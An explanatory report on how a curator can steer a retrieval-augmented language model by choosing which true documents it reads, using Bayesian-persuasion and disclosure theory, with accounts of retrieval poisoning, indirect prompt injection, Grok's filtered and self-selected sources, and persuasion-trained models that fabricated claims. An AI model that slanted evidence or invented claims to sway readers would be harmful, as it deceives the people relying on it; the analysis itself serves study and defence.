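# Steering AI judgments by choosing which true documents a model reads

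## How a model judges from retrieved documents, and what a curator can change

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives a few of them to a language model, which writes its answer from them. Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity work this way, as do many systems that companies run over their own files. A model's training ends at some date and leaves out most private material, so Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, call RAG the default way to give a model knowledge that its parameters do not hold.

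The method also makes the answer depend on which documents the model gets. Even if every document in the collection is accurate, someone who wants a particular answer can push the model towards it by influencing which ones it reads. This report calls that person the curator. Economists, who studied the same situation between people long before language models existed, say "sender". The reader is the model or human who has to judge. The candidate pool is all the relevant documents the reader might have seen, and the record is the ones it does see. The record can mislead if it doesn't represent the pool, which the reader usually can't see.

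### From a collection to a context window

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words each. A neural network called an encoder turned each passage into an embedding vector, a long list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. Training makes the arrows for texts on similar subjects point in similar directions. When a question comes in, an encoder turns it into an arrow too, and the system fetches the passages whose arrows match it best. During training, the system fetched five or ten passages per question and joined them to the question as input for the model that wrote the answer.

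A common measure of the match is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows. For a question q and a passage d with embeddings E(q) and E(d), it is

similarity(q, d) = E(q) · E(d) / (‖E(q)‖ × ‖E(d)‖)

where the top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides out the lengths of the arrows. Take a toy space with two dimensions and a question at (3, 4). A passage at (6, 8) points the same way and scores 1, although its arrow is twice as long. A passage at (4, 3) scores 24/25, or 0.96. A passage at (4, −3) scores 0. The system then keeps the k highest scorers. With k = 2, the passages at (6, 8) and (4, 3) go into the context window, which is the text a model can read at one time when it produces an answer. The passage at (4, −3) stays outside, and for the purposes of this answer it might as well not exist.

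The score measures how close a passage is to the question in subject and wording. It does not account for whether the passage is true, whether it repeats another passage, or whether the top k passages together represent both sides of a disputed question. Ten passages from one side can fill the context window just because their wording resembles the question's.

Working systems add further steps, described in order by Tang and colleagues, and most of these involve a selection by a person or a program. Before any question arrives, the designer decides how to divide the documents. The system may rewrite the question before searching. It often runs a word-matching search alongside the embedding search and merges the two lists. A second model, the reranker, may then reorder the candidates, and another step may trim them. In "agentic" RAG, the language model controls whether to search, what to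 search for and when to stop. Mistakes in these steps can be hard to trace. Tang and colleagues note that when a system phrases a query badly, the only sign is a weaker answer. Designers can't avoid selection by showing the model everything, because models make poorer use of long inputs.

The retrieved documents don't determine the answer alone, because the model also draws on what it learned in training. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues found that when no retrieved passage contained the answer, their system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time. Their model was tiny by present standards, and a current one would have learned far more. But they also showed that swapping the collection updates the system's knowledge without retraining. This is an advantage, as they said, and it also gives whoever controls the collection influence over the answers.

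### Three powers over the record

A curator has the most influence when they supply everything the model reads, as when a litigant gives a model a folder of exhibits to assess or a seller pastes ten genuine customer reviews into a prompt. No retriever filters the documents, and no rival documents compete for space. If the curator may not lie, the only remaining limits are the documents available to choose from and the model's prior beliefs.

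Adding documents to a shared collection is a weaker power, but many more people have it. Anyone can publish a web page, and an employee can put memos on a company drive. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) cites a conservative estimate that a malicious editor could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. *Epistemic Bias Injection* (Wu and Saxena, 2025) defines this kind of curator for the case where every added passage is true. The attacker can insert a limited number of passages but cannot change the retriever or anything already in the collection. Because the retriever returns a fixed number of passages, k, each new passage that ranks in the top k pushes an old one out. The curator's passages therefore have to outrank existing ones on relevance, but the curator has an advantage over most honest authors, who did not write with this particular question in mind.

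Whoever runs the search can filter or rank what it returns. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) describes how this works in research agents, which search many times before they write a long answer. The agent sends a query, the search tool returns a list of documents, and a reranker passes only some of them to the agent. What the agent reads also shapes its next query, so dropping a document early can turn later searches away from a whole side of the question. That reranker, like most, is meant to improve quality, but its operator could also use it to remove the strongest opposing document. A curator who can only add documents can't remove that document, only bury it under others.

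*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a survey by Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), similarly sorts attacks on evidence by where they occur: manipulation of the evidence itself, poisoning of the collection and manipulation of retrieval. This scheme fits poorly when one party legitimately supplies the whole record, because that party doesn't need to attack anything.

### Grok's sources in 2025

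Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, provides two public examples of a model's sources being skewed, and the less famous one is closer to curation. In February 2025 users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation. The line instructed the model to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change, blamed an employee who had made it without approval, and said the company reverted it as soon as people pointed it out. The instruction filtered out documents purely because of the conclusion they supported. Users caught it because xAI lets people inspect its prompts, but the same rule would have been much harder to spot inside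 a reranker.

In July 2025, Willison (*Grok*, 2025) asked the newly released Grok 4 whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and requested a one-word answer. On his first attempt, the model's visible reasoning showed it searching the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject before it answered "Israel". In another user's run, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". The answer changed along with the choice of sources, though two runs are little evidence that one caused the other. Reporters from the news agency AFP saw the same behaviour when they asked about colonising Mars, according to eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, but Grok did not cite Musk in most of their tests.

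The reports hold up, but the evidence suggests that Grok 4, not a curator, chose the lopsided record through its own search queries, and that nobody at xAI told it to. Willison found no instruction to consult Musk in the system prompt. For controversial questions, the prompt called for sources representing all parties and told the model to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) had covered the instruction about media bias a few days earlier. Willison guessed that the model had inferred whose opinion counted from who had built it, and xAI soon gave much the same explanation. *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the company said this was not the policy it wanted and added a line requiring answers to come from independent analysis. Small changes in a question's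 wording could also change what the model did. When Willison asked whom "one" should support rather than whom Grok supported, it ran five searches and returned a table of arguments from both sides.

xAI's repair of a related fault was itself a filter. Asked for its surname, Grok had searched the web and picked up a viral joke about itself. The company's new instruction, which Willison (2025) also reproduced, told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. That seems a sensible rule. Every operator of a RAG system has to exclude something, and the power to filter only becomes a problem when the reader takes the result for an unfiltered one.

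### False documents and hidden instructions

Most research on attacks through retrieved documents concerns planting lies or commands rather than selecting true documents. Zou and colleagues studied an attacker who picks a question and a wrong answer, for example that Tim Cook is the chief executive of OpenAI, and plants texts that assert it. The retriever must fetch each text for the question, and the model must give the wrong answer when it reads that text. With five planted texts per question in a collection of 2,681,468 clean ones, the attack succeeded on 97% of the questions in one dataset. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that such attacks work only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved.

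A curator who adds true documents faces the same retrieval condition, but must then lead the model to the wrong conclusion using only accurate statements. This is close to impossible for a plain question of fact, such as who runs a company. It becomes feasible when the honest answer depends on weighing many pieces of conflicting evidence.

Prompt injection relies on commands. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker can hide instructions in material that a model is likely to retrieve. The model receives instructions and data in one stream of text, so it may obey what it should only read. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and some additional sources and confirmed about 15,300 injected instructions, roughly 70% of them in parts of a page that a browser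 does not display. In their tests on 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models reading plain text, and the rate fell to about 1% or less when the page kept its structure. One recurring template, found on 540 pages of a single site, comes close to curation in its aim because it declares the page the authoritative source on its topic and instructs models to trust no other.

A defender can look for signs of these attacks, using a fact-checker to catch false statements and a filter to look for commands addressed to the model. Wu and Saxena stress that one-sided true passages contain neither, and they built and measured attacks that use such passages. Attackers don't even have to write new text. Wei and colleagues describe work in which attackers misled detectors of false news by inserting real comments from real users. A defender can inspect every document in a curated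 record, find each one sound, and still miss the slant, because it is a property of the whole set.

### What selection does to a probability

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how large the effect can be. It is easiest to use with odds. If a claim has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 50% means odds of 1 and a probability of 80% means odds of 4. The rule then reads:

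odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

Suppose 20 sound, independent studies have tested a claim, such as that a drug works. Each study favours the claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. A favourable study therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and an opposing study divides them by 1.5. The odds start at 1. If eight studies favour the claim and twelve oppose it, the eight favourable studies cancel eight of the opposing ones. The remaining four reduce the odds to 1/1.5⁴, or about 0.20, so a reader of all 20 studies should give the claim a probability of about 16%.

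A curator who wants the claim to look true shows the reader only five of the favourable studies. A naive reader, who treats them as a random sample of the pool, multiplies 1.5 by itself five times, gets odds of 7.6 and concludes that the claim is 88% likely. The studies are genuine and the multiplication is correct, but the reader is wrong to assume random sampling. Five studies drawn at random from this pool would all be favourable only about once in 277 draws.

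A selection-aware reader allows for how the curator chose the record. If this reader knows that the curator held 20 studies and would show five favourable ones whenever five existed, then seeing five tells the reader only that at least five of the 20 came out in favour. That happens with probability 0.9997 if the claim is true and 0.949 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 1.05, so the reader's probability for the claim barely moves, ending at about 51%.

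| Reader | What the reader takes as evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees all 20 studies | 8 in favour, 12 against | 0.20 | 16% |
| Naive, sees five | 5 random studies, all in favour | 7.6 | 88% |
| Selection-aware, sees five | at least 5 of 20 in favour | 1.05 | 51% |

Knowing about the selection protects the reader from the curator but doesn't supply the missing information. The five studies don't show how the other fifteen came out, so this reader can do no better than 51%, which is still far from 16%.

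The protection also depends on knowing the curator's rule and the size of the pool. The same five studies would justify a probability of 69% if the pool had held ten, and the naive reader's 88% if it had held only five. If the curator's rule were to show every favourable study, five shown out of 20 would mean that the other fifteen were unfavourable, and the probability would be below 2%. A model that receives five passages from a retriever usually has no information about the rule or the size of the pool.

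A curator who can only add documents can do similar damage without hiding any. For example, the curator could leave all 20 studies in place and add twelve accurate passages, each restating one of the eight favourable studies in new words. A reader who counts every passage as a separate study would then see twenty in favour and twelve against, and arrive at 96%. The right answer is still 16%, because a restatement adds no new evidence. Language models do not do this arithmetic when they answer, so the figures are a standard for judging their answers, not a prediction of them. But the finding that planted falsehoods work when they outnumber correct texts suggests that the number of passages on each side affects their answers.

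## A prosecutor who chooses what to investigate: the most a curator can gain

The selection-aware reader in the drug example ended at 51%, almost exactly where they started. But a curator can still gain from steering a reader who understands the curator's motives and methods, as Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion*. In their best-known example, a prosecutor obtains twice as many convictions as there are guilty defendants, even though the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor gathered the evidence and reasons about it correctly. They also proved that no other form of communication, honest or dishonest, can gain a curator more from such a reader, so their result is an upper limit against which to measure weaker curators.

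### The prosecutor's best investigation

The prosecutor and the judge both start from a 30% probability that the defendant is guilty. The judge thinks convicting an innocent defendant is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Before he learns anything about the case, he chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run, and what to ask an expert witness. The judge sees these choices, and the law requires him to report everything the investigation finds.

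Two numbers describe an investigation with two possible results: how often it incriminates a guilty defendant and how often it incriminates an innocent one. Suppose it incriminates every guilty defendant and a share x of the innocent. After an incriminating result, Bayes' rule gives the probability of guilt as

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

The judge convicts if this is at least 0.5, which requires 0.7x to be at most 0.3, so x can be at most 3/7. The prosecutor chooses x = 3/7. The investigation then incriminates 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of defendants, and the judge convicts all of them.

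Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The investigation puts the 30 guilty defendants in one group with 30 innocent ones and clears the other 40. The judge can't tell the members of the mixed group apart, and each is as likely to be guilty as not, so she convicts all 60. The prosecutor has no reason to leave a guilty defendant out of the group, because each one makes it possible to convict one innocent defendant too.

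| Investigation | Innocent defendants incriminated | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 70% |
| Reveals the truth | 0 | 30% | 100% |
| Prosecutor's best | 3/7 | 60% | 70% |
| Overreaches | 1/2 | 0% | 70% |

At exactly 50%, the judge has no reason to prefer either verdict, and the model assumes that she convicts. This assumption matters little because if the prosecutor lowers x to 0.42, she has a definite reason to convict and still convicts 59.4% of defendants.

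The last column of the table shows that the prosecutor's best investigation does not make the judge's verdicts more accurate. She is right 70% of the time, the same as when there is no investigation and she acquits everyone. This is true even though her beliefs are correct at every step.

### Beliefs that average to the prior

Kamenica and Gentzkow's general result rests on a condition called Bayes plausibility: the beliefs that an investigation can produce, weighted by how often it produces them, must average to the prior. Here the judge ends at 0 in 40% of cases and at 0.5 in 60%, and

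0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

Conversely, for any set of beliefs and weights that averages to the prior, some investigation produces it. The prosecutor can therefore choose such a set and work backwards to the investigation. To find the chance that an innocent defendant gets the incriminating result, he multiplies the judge's belief in innocence after that result (0.5) by the probability of the result (0.6), then divides by the prior probability of innocence (0.7), which gives 3/7.

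This condition doesn't hold for a naive reader. In the drug example, the reader started at 50%, and a curator with 20 studies could find five favourable ones about 97% of the time, which moved the reader to 88%. The reader's average belief therefore rose far above the prior, which can't happen to someone who reasons correctly about the selection. The ceiling in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model applies only to rational readers.

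The prosecutor's best choice for any prior can be found from a graph of his chance of a conviction against the judge's belief. The chance is 0 when the belief is below 0.5 and 1 when it is 0.5 or higher. If an investigation can lead to two beliefs, his average chance of a conviction is the height, at the prior, of the straight line between the graph's points at those beliefs. He therefore wants the line that is highest at the prior. For a prior of 0.3, that line connects the point at belief 0, where the chance is 0, to the point at belief 0.5, where the chance is 1, and its height at 0.3 is 0.6. Repeating this for every prior produces a new curve, the concave closure, which equals twice the prior up to 0.5 and 1 after that. Economists call this procedure concavification. The gap between the new curve and the original graph at any prior is the prosecutor's gain from persuasion.

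The prosecutor gains because the graph has a jump. If the judge instead set a penalty in proportion to the probability of guilt, and the prosecutor cared only about the average penalty, the graph would be a straight line and no investigation would help him. Likewise, a curator can gain more from a model that gives a yes-or-no verdict than from one that reports a well-judged probability, unless someone then applies a cut-off to that probability. A higher cut-off also reduces the gain. A judge who convicted only when the probability of guilt was at least 90% would convict at most 0.3/0.9, or one third, of defendants, barely more than the 30% who are guilty.

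### Why the prosecutor needs to tie his own hands

The 60% depends on commitment, which means the prosecutor makes a binding choice of what to investigate and report before he knows the facts. Without commitment, he could secretly repeat any investigation that cleared the defendant and report only an incriminating result. Two independent attempts would incriminate an innocent defendant at least once with probability 1 − (4/7)², or about 67%. A judge who expected this would put the probability of guilt after an incriminating report at 39% and acquit, so the prosecutor would win no convictions.

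Concealment alone does less harm to the prosecutor's case. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that he may even be free to withhold the result, provided that the judge knows which investigation he ran and he can't fake an outcome, because she then treats silence as a bad result.

He also needs control over what gets investigated. In the model, no unexpected witness can clear one of the 30 innocent defendants in the mixed group. A prosecutor's legal duty to disclose evidence that favours the accused makes it fair to assume that he reports honestly, but it would also require him to disclose such a witness's testimony.

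Some real settings come close to the model. Medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before they enrol anyone, and a school can fix a coarse grading policy before it knows how its students will do. A curator of existing documents is usually in a different position, because other people wrote the documents, the curator has often read them before deciding which to show, and the reader doesn't see the rule behind the choice. The operator of a search tool has the best chance of committing to a rule, since a published ranking rule that applies to every query resembles a grading policy. But the operator must also be held to the rule it publishes. xAI let users read Grok's system prompt, but an employee could still add a line to it without approval.

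### How much survives without commitment

Later work covers what a curator can achieve with weaker powers. The results describe equilibria, which are combinations of strategies where neither side would gain by changing its strategy alone. A game can have several equilibria, so a proof that a curator can reach 60% in one of them does not mean he will reach it.

*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) studies a sender who knows the truth and may make any true statement, however vague. This is the closest model for a curator who has already read the files. Under these conditions, the prosecutor gains nothing. To get 60% of defendants convicted, he would have to give the judge the convicting message for 3/7 of the innocent defendants and withhold it for the rest. But if the message is available for every innocent defendant, he will always want to use it. The judge knows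 this, stops believing the message, and convicts only the 30% of defendants whose guilt the prosecutor can prove.

The gain returns when cases differ in more than guilt or innocence. Suppose there are 100 equally likely kinds of case, 30 guilty and 70 innocent, and a witness statement placing the defendant near the scene exists in all 30 guilty cases and 30 of the innocent ones. A prosecutor who shows the statement whenever he has it gets convictions in those 60 cases. He doesn't need to commit to a rule in advance, because he can't show the statement in the other 40 cases, where it doesn't exist. Titova and Zhang proved that with a continuous range of possible cases and a choice between two actions, some equilibrium always gives the sender the full commitment payoff. With a finite number of cases, he gets close to that payoff if each case is improbable enough. However, their sender can choose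 any true statement, while a curator can choose only from documents that someone has written.

In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2026) consider a sender who doesn't know the truth at first, runs tests in private and chooses which results to show. The receiver doesn't know how many tests the sender could run. In their main example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a buyer adopts it only if it is at least 75% likely to be good. A seller with commitment would choose a test that passes every good product and one in three bad products, and would sell two thirds of the time.

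Without commitment, the seller can do just as well by using a stricter test. Suppose the seller can always run one test, and after each test has a 50% chance of being able to run another. By the formulas in the example, the seller should then use a test that passes every good product but only one bad product in five. The seller repeats it as often as possible and shows a single pass if any test produces one. Taken at face value, a pass would justify an 83% belief that the product is good. The buyer allows for the hidden retries, lowers that belief to 75%, and still buys.

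Arieli and Stewart proved that this works generally under two conditions. The sender must always be able to run at least one test, and the receiver must have a "punishing" response that the sender likes no better than any outcome of the commitment solution. A sender whose wishes don't depend on the truth, like the prosecutor, always meets the second condition. But if the sender sometimes has no test to run, silence can have an innocent explanation. The sender can then get the full payoff only if, in every state of the world, the chance of having no test is no greater than the chance of the sender's worst outcome. Under the prosecutor's plan a guilty defendant never goes free, so the prosecutor can't reach the exact 60% if there is any chance of having no test.

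Hidden tests do more damage when a sender who has already had a success would still be tempted to seek a better result. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who publicly commits to a first experiment but may then run others in secret. Drug companies can do something similar with trials after a drug's approval. The paper cites a count of 4,209 trials that had to report results to the US Food and Drug Administration, of which only about 41% did so within the required year.

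A buyer might purchase nothing if the probability of good quality is below one third, two units if it is between one third and two thirds, and three units if it is higher. If the prior is 20%, the best experiment the seller can commit to raises the buyer's estimate to one third in 60% of cases and lowers it to zero in the rest, for average sales of 1.2 units. Revealing the truth would sell only 0.6 on average. But once the buyer's estimate is one third, the seller wants to run a decisive test in secret and show the result only if the product is good. A buyer who suspects this treats the absence of a decisive test as bad news, lowers the estimate below one third and buys nothing. Dai and colleagues proved that in such cases the sender cannot get the commitment payoff in any equilibrium if the receiver is uncertain enough about how many extra experiments the sender could run. If the buyer knows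 the number, the seller can run that many meaningless experiments and show them all, which proves that nothing is hidden.

In some equilibria, the prosecutor can still win convictions in 60% of cases under this kind of secrecy, because a conviction is already the best he can get and further proof would gain him nothing. If the number of hidden experiments is unlimited, there is also an equilibrium in which he reveals the truth and wins convictions in only 30% of cases.

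The results for hidden tests differ partly because they rest on different assumptions about what the receiver can believe. In Arieli and Stewart's main theorem, the receiver can dismiss even conclusive proof if it arrives unexpectedly, while Dai and colleagues require the receiver to accept it. When Arieli and Stewart add a similar requirement, the two papers' conditions are the same for senders whose wishes don't depend on the truth. A language model that reads a genuine and conclusive document will probably believe it, so the stricter assumption seems to fit retrieval better.

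### Language models in the prosecutor's role

These theorems assume a reader who knows the prior, the curator's goal and the chance of every result. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used the theory to build a benchmark in which one language model tries to persuade another. It took 475 disputed claims from four collections of human arguments and debates. The receiver, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rated its position on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support, and the sender tried to move it towards support in either one message or three rounds.

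DeepSeek-R1 was the most persuasive of the seven senders, with an average gain of 0.23 points in one round and 1.27 in three. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 0.14 and 1.04, and GPT-4o 0.06 and 0.62. All are old models by now. In a single round, the choice of receiver mattered even more than the choice of sender. DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral-7B by 1.48 points, over six times as far as it moved Llama. Rewarding a small Llama model for shifting the receiver, through reinforcement learning, raised its three-round gain from 0.21 to 0.38. The training also made it more persuasive against Mistral-7B, which was not used in training.

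The larger gains are hard to explain if the receiver is rational. If the seven steps cover equal ranges of probability and the receiver's starting beliefs are right on average, concavification limits the average gain to less than one point, because the concave closure of such a staircase is always less than one step above it. The steps may not be equal, but gains of 1.27 and 1.48 suggest that the receivers were swayed by argument more than a careful reader would be.

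The benchmark provides little evidence about selecting documents. The senders wrote their own arguments instead of choosing from a fixed pool, and the score measured the change in stance, not whether the sender's statements were true. Cheng and You found that appeals to evidence and credibility were among the most common strategies, but a sender can appeal to evidence without choosing among real documents. The results also can't show how close any model came to the best possible selection, because there was no fixed pool to select from.

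In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) had language models play the prosecutor and the judge. They found a real investigation too hard to model in words, so their prosecutor selectively presented existing evidence. To imitate commitment, they put the key parts of the prosecutor's instructions into the judge's prompt. The prosecutor could still describe an innocent defendant as guilty, and they measured how often it did. Leaving its instructions out of the judge's prompt had little effect on that rate. They suggest that repeated play makes the prosecutor protect its reputation even without commitment, but the judge model may instead have made little use of the instructions.

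Court records set a firmer limit on what a sender can use. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) split trials at London's Old Bailey into separate pieces of evidence and showed them to models acting as the court. The evidence most favourable to conviction came first in one condition and last in the other. Larger models' beliefs correlated moderately with an approximate Bayesian calculation and depended only partly on the order. This is mildly reassuring about models as readers, but the experiment did not test omission, because the models eventually saw all the evidence.

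Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models as prosecutors on 1,121 games built from the same trials and kept another 100 for testing. The instructions restricted each prosecutor to a fixed set of evidence, and the reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror, another model, moved towards conviction. Against a juror that started at 10%, training raised a small Qwen model's average shift from 49 to 86 percentage points and its invented claims from about one per game to more than six. When asked about their own inventions, the models failed to recognise some of them as false. Penalties for misconduct, combined with guidance on acceptable strategies and a few clean demonstrations, gave a better balance between persuasion and honesty. The economic models assume that a sender can't fabricate, but when the sender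 is a language model, someone has to enforce that rule by checking each claim against the evidence.

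## A curator who can stay silent: what missing evidence tells a reader

Checking each claim against the evidence catches a curator who invents things, but not one who leaves a document out. The reader can still learn something from the omission. An employer who sees an applicant's grades for every course but one will probably guess that the missing grade is poor. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under the right conditions, this kind of guess forces a curator to disclose everything, a result economists call unraveling. A system that reads retrieved documents rarely meets those conditions, and later models show what a curator can gain when one of them fails.

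### Why silence can force full disclosure

Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* explains the argument with students' grades. Suppose grade averages run evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and each student can show an employer an official transcript or show nothing. If only students with 3.8 or more show theirs, the rest range from 2.0 to 3.8, so an employer who sees no transcript expects an average of 2.9. Every silent student above 2.9 would therefore gain by showing a transcript. Once they do, the silent group runs from 2.0 to 2.9 and the employer expects 2.45. Students between 2.45 and 2.9 then have a reason to show theirs too, which lowers the expectation to about 2.2. This continues until the employer assumes that a student who shows no transcript has a 2.0.

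A short proof rules out any other stopping point. Let P be the quality the reader assigns to a silent curator. Every curator whose true quality is above P will disclose, so no silent curator is above P. If the reader's belief is correct, P is also the average quality of the silent curators. But a group whose quality ranges up to P averages less than P, unless P is the lowest possible quality.

The argument works only if the reader knows that the curator has the evidence. The reader must also know which conclusion the curator wants, to tell which kind of evidence is missing. The evidence must be verifiable, so that the curator can withhold it but can't fake it. Disclosure must be free. The reader must be sceptical about silence, and the curator must expect this. These conditions explain why the prosecutor who knew the truth but couldn't commit to a rule gained nothing.

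Even a small cost of disclosure can let some curators stay silent. In models from the early 1980s that Smith sets out, a curator discloses only if the gain in the reader's opinion exceeds the cost. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and curators below some threshold T stay silent, the reader expects a silent curator to have quality T/2. A curator at the threshold is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so T minus the cost equals T/2, and T is twice the cost. A cost of 0.05 therefore lets the worst tenth of curators stay silent. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) adds that a cost stops unraveling only if it is large enough that some curators would rather be taken for the worst type than pay to disclose.

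A curator may have limited space for the documents a language model reads, so they may have left one out simply to make room for a better one. A curator can also hide a date. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models a sender who has an accurate observation of something that keeps changing and can pay to certify the observation's age. Senders pay if their observations are fresh enough and otherwise stay quiet. By the same logic, a reader who finds an undated figure in a record has some reason to suspect that it is old.

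### When the curator may have nothing to show

The most important condition for retrieval is that the reader knows the evidence exists. Ronald Dye dropped this condition in a 1985 model, in which the curator sometimes has no evidence and cannot prove it. A curator with bad news can therefore pretend to have no evidence.

Let quality again run evenly from 0 to 1, and suppose that the curator holds proof of it half the time. If curators with proof stay silent below T, the average quality behind a silence is

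(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × T × T/2) / (0.5 + 0.5 × T)

The first term in the numerator represents the curators who have no proof, whose average quality is 0.5. The second represents those who are hiding proof, whose average quality is T/2. The denominator is the total probability of silence, so the fraction gives the average quality of all silent curators. A curator at the threshold is indifferent between speaking and staying silent, so T must equal that average. This gives T² + 2T − 1 = 0, so T = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

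Curators with proof of quality below 0.41 therefore stay silent, and the reader rates every silent curator at 0.41. This rating is right on average, but a curator hiding proof of quality 0.1 gets the same rating as one with no evidence. Curators with no evidence are rated too low, since their true average is 0.5.

The same calculation works for any probability p that the curator has no evidence. The threshold is √p / (1 + √p), and the curator is hiding evidence in a fraction 1 − √p of all silences.

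| Chance that the curator has evidence | Silent below this quality | Silences that hide evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |
| 100% | 0 | – |

A 1% chance that the curator has nothing is enough to let the worst 9% of cases stay hidden.

The reader doesn't need to be told the curator's threshold. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) describes two opposing effects of raising it: the curator is more likely to be withholding something when silent, but what is withheld is less bad on average. The first effect is stronger until the threshold reaches the reader's belief about silence, and the second is stronger after that. In equilibrium the threshold equals that belief, which Smith notes is also the lowest belief that any disclosure policy could justify. A reader who knows p and the spread of quality can therefore calculate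 the belief for every possible threshold and adopt the lowest.

A reader who doesn't know p, the probability that a curator holds evidence, can rate silence too low or too high. Suppose p is 50% and the reader applies the unraveling rule anyway, rating every silence at 0. Curators with evidence will then disclose all of it, so only those without any are silent, and the reader underrates them by 0.5 on average. A reader who treats silence as uninformative and rates it at 0.5 does better. Curators will hide anything below 0.5, so the true average behind a silence will be 0.42, and the reader will overrate it by only 0.08. But if p is 99%, the true average falls to about 0.25. The same reader then overrates silence by about 0.25, and about half of all curators are silent.

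Smith suggests that Dye's model suits drug companies, because investors often can't tell whether a trial has produced results yet. The model fits company earnings less well, since managers almost always know something about them. Managers also publish more bad news than these models predict, perhaps because they care about their reputation or fear lawsuits. A curator who deals with an AI model only once, and anonymously, has neither of these reasons to be candid.

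### Many documents and an unknown pool

A curator with one piece of evidence can only show it or hide it, but a curator with hundreds can also shape the pattern in the evidence that remains. Gao (2023), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, proved that a curator with a large dataset can do best by imitation, which means dropping observations until the rest look like the complete data that a better state of the world would have produced.

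One of Gao's examples concerns a program that predicts rain. A good program and a poor one produce four kinds of result in different proportions. Suppose that the seller of a poor program has 900 past forecasts:

| Result | Good program | Poor program | Seller has | Seller shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted dry, was dry | 60% | 40% | 360 | 360 |
| Predicted rain, had rain | 20% | 20% | 180 | 120 |
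| Predicted rain, was dry | 10% | 30% | 270 | 60 |
| Predicted dry, had rain | 10% | 10% | 90 | 60 |

The remaining 600 forecasts have exactly the proportions of a good program's record. To match them, the seller kept 120 mistakes and dropped 60 correct predictions of rain. The seller is limited by the supply of correct dry forecasts, which a good program produces 1.5 times as often as a poor one does. The seller of a poor program therefore needs 1.5 times as much data as an honest seller to present a record of the same size.

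A reader who knew that the seller had 900 forecasts would see at once that 300 were missing. Gao shows that the seller can't mislead such a reader, because unraveling applies again. But if the size of the pool is uncertain, an honest seller with 600 forecasts and a dishonest one with 900 present the same record. In Gao's worked case, the program is equally likely to be good or poor, and the most likely pool size is half the maximum. If the maximum is 1,000 forecasts, Gao's formulas give these beliefs:

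| Forecasts shown | Reader's probability that the program is good |
|---|---|
| 300 | 31% |
| 500 | 57% |
| 600 | 73% |
| 667 or more | 100% |

The seller of a poor program with 900 forecasts raises the reader's confidence that the program is good to 73%. The seller of a good program who has only 300 forecasts and shows them all gets 31%, below the 50% the reader started with. As in Dye's model, the reader is right on average but underrates honest curators who have little evidence. Studying the record more closely doesn't help, because its proportions don't reveal the omission. Gao points out that an observer would need some idea of how much data the sender ought to have. The drug example had the same problem, because the meaning of five favourable studies depended on how many studies existed.

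Gao proved that splitting results into finer categories never hurts the reader and may make imitation harder. For instance, a good program might be three times as likely as a poor one to get one kind of storm right. If the record had to report those storms separately, the poor program's seller would need three times as much data to imitate the good one. The theory assumes datasets so large that chance hardly affects them, and a seller who can drop any observation. Ordinary documents are fewer and often refer to each other, so removing some may leave traces that removing forecasts doesn't.

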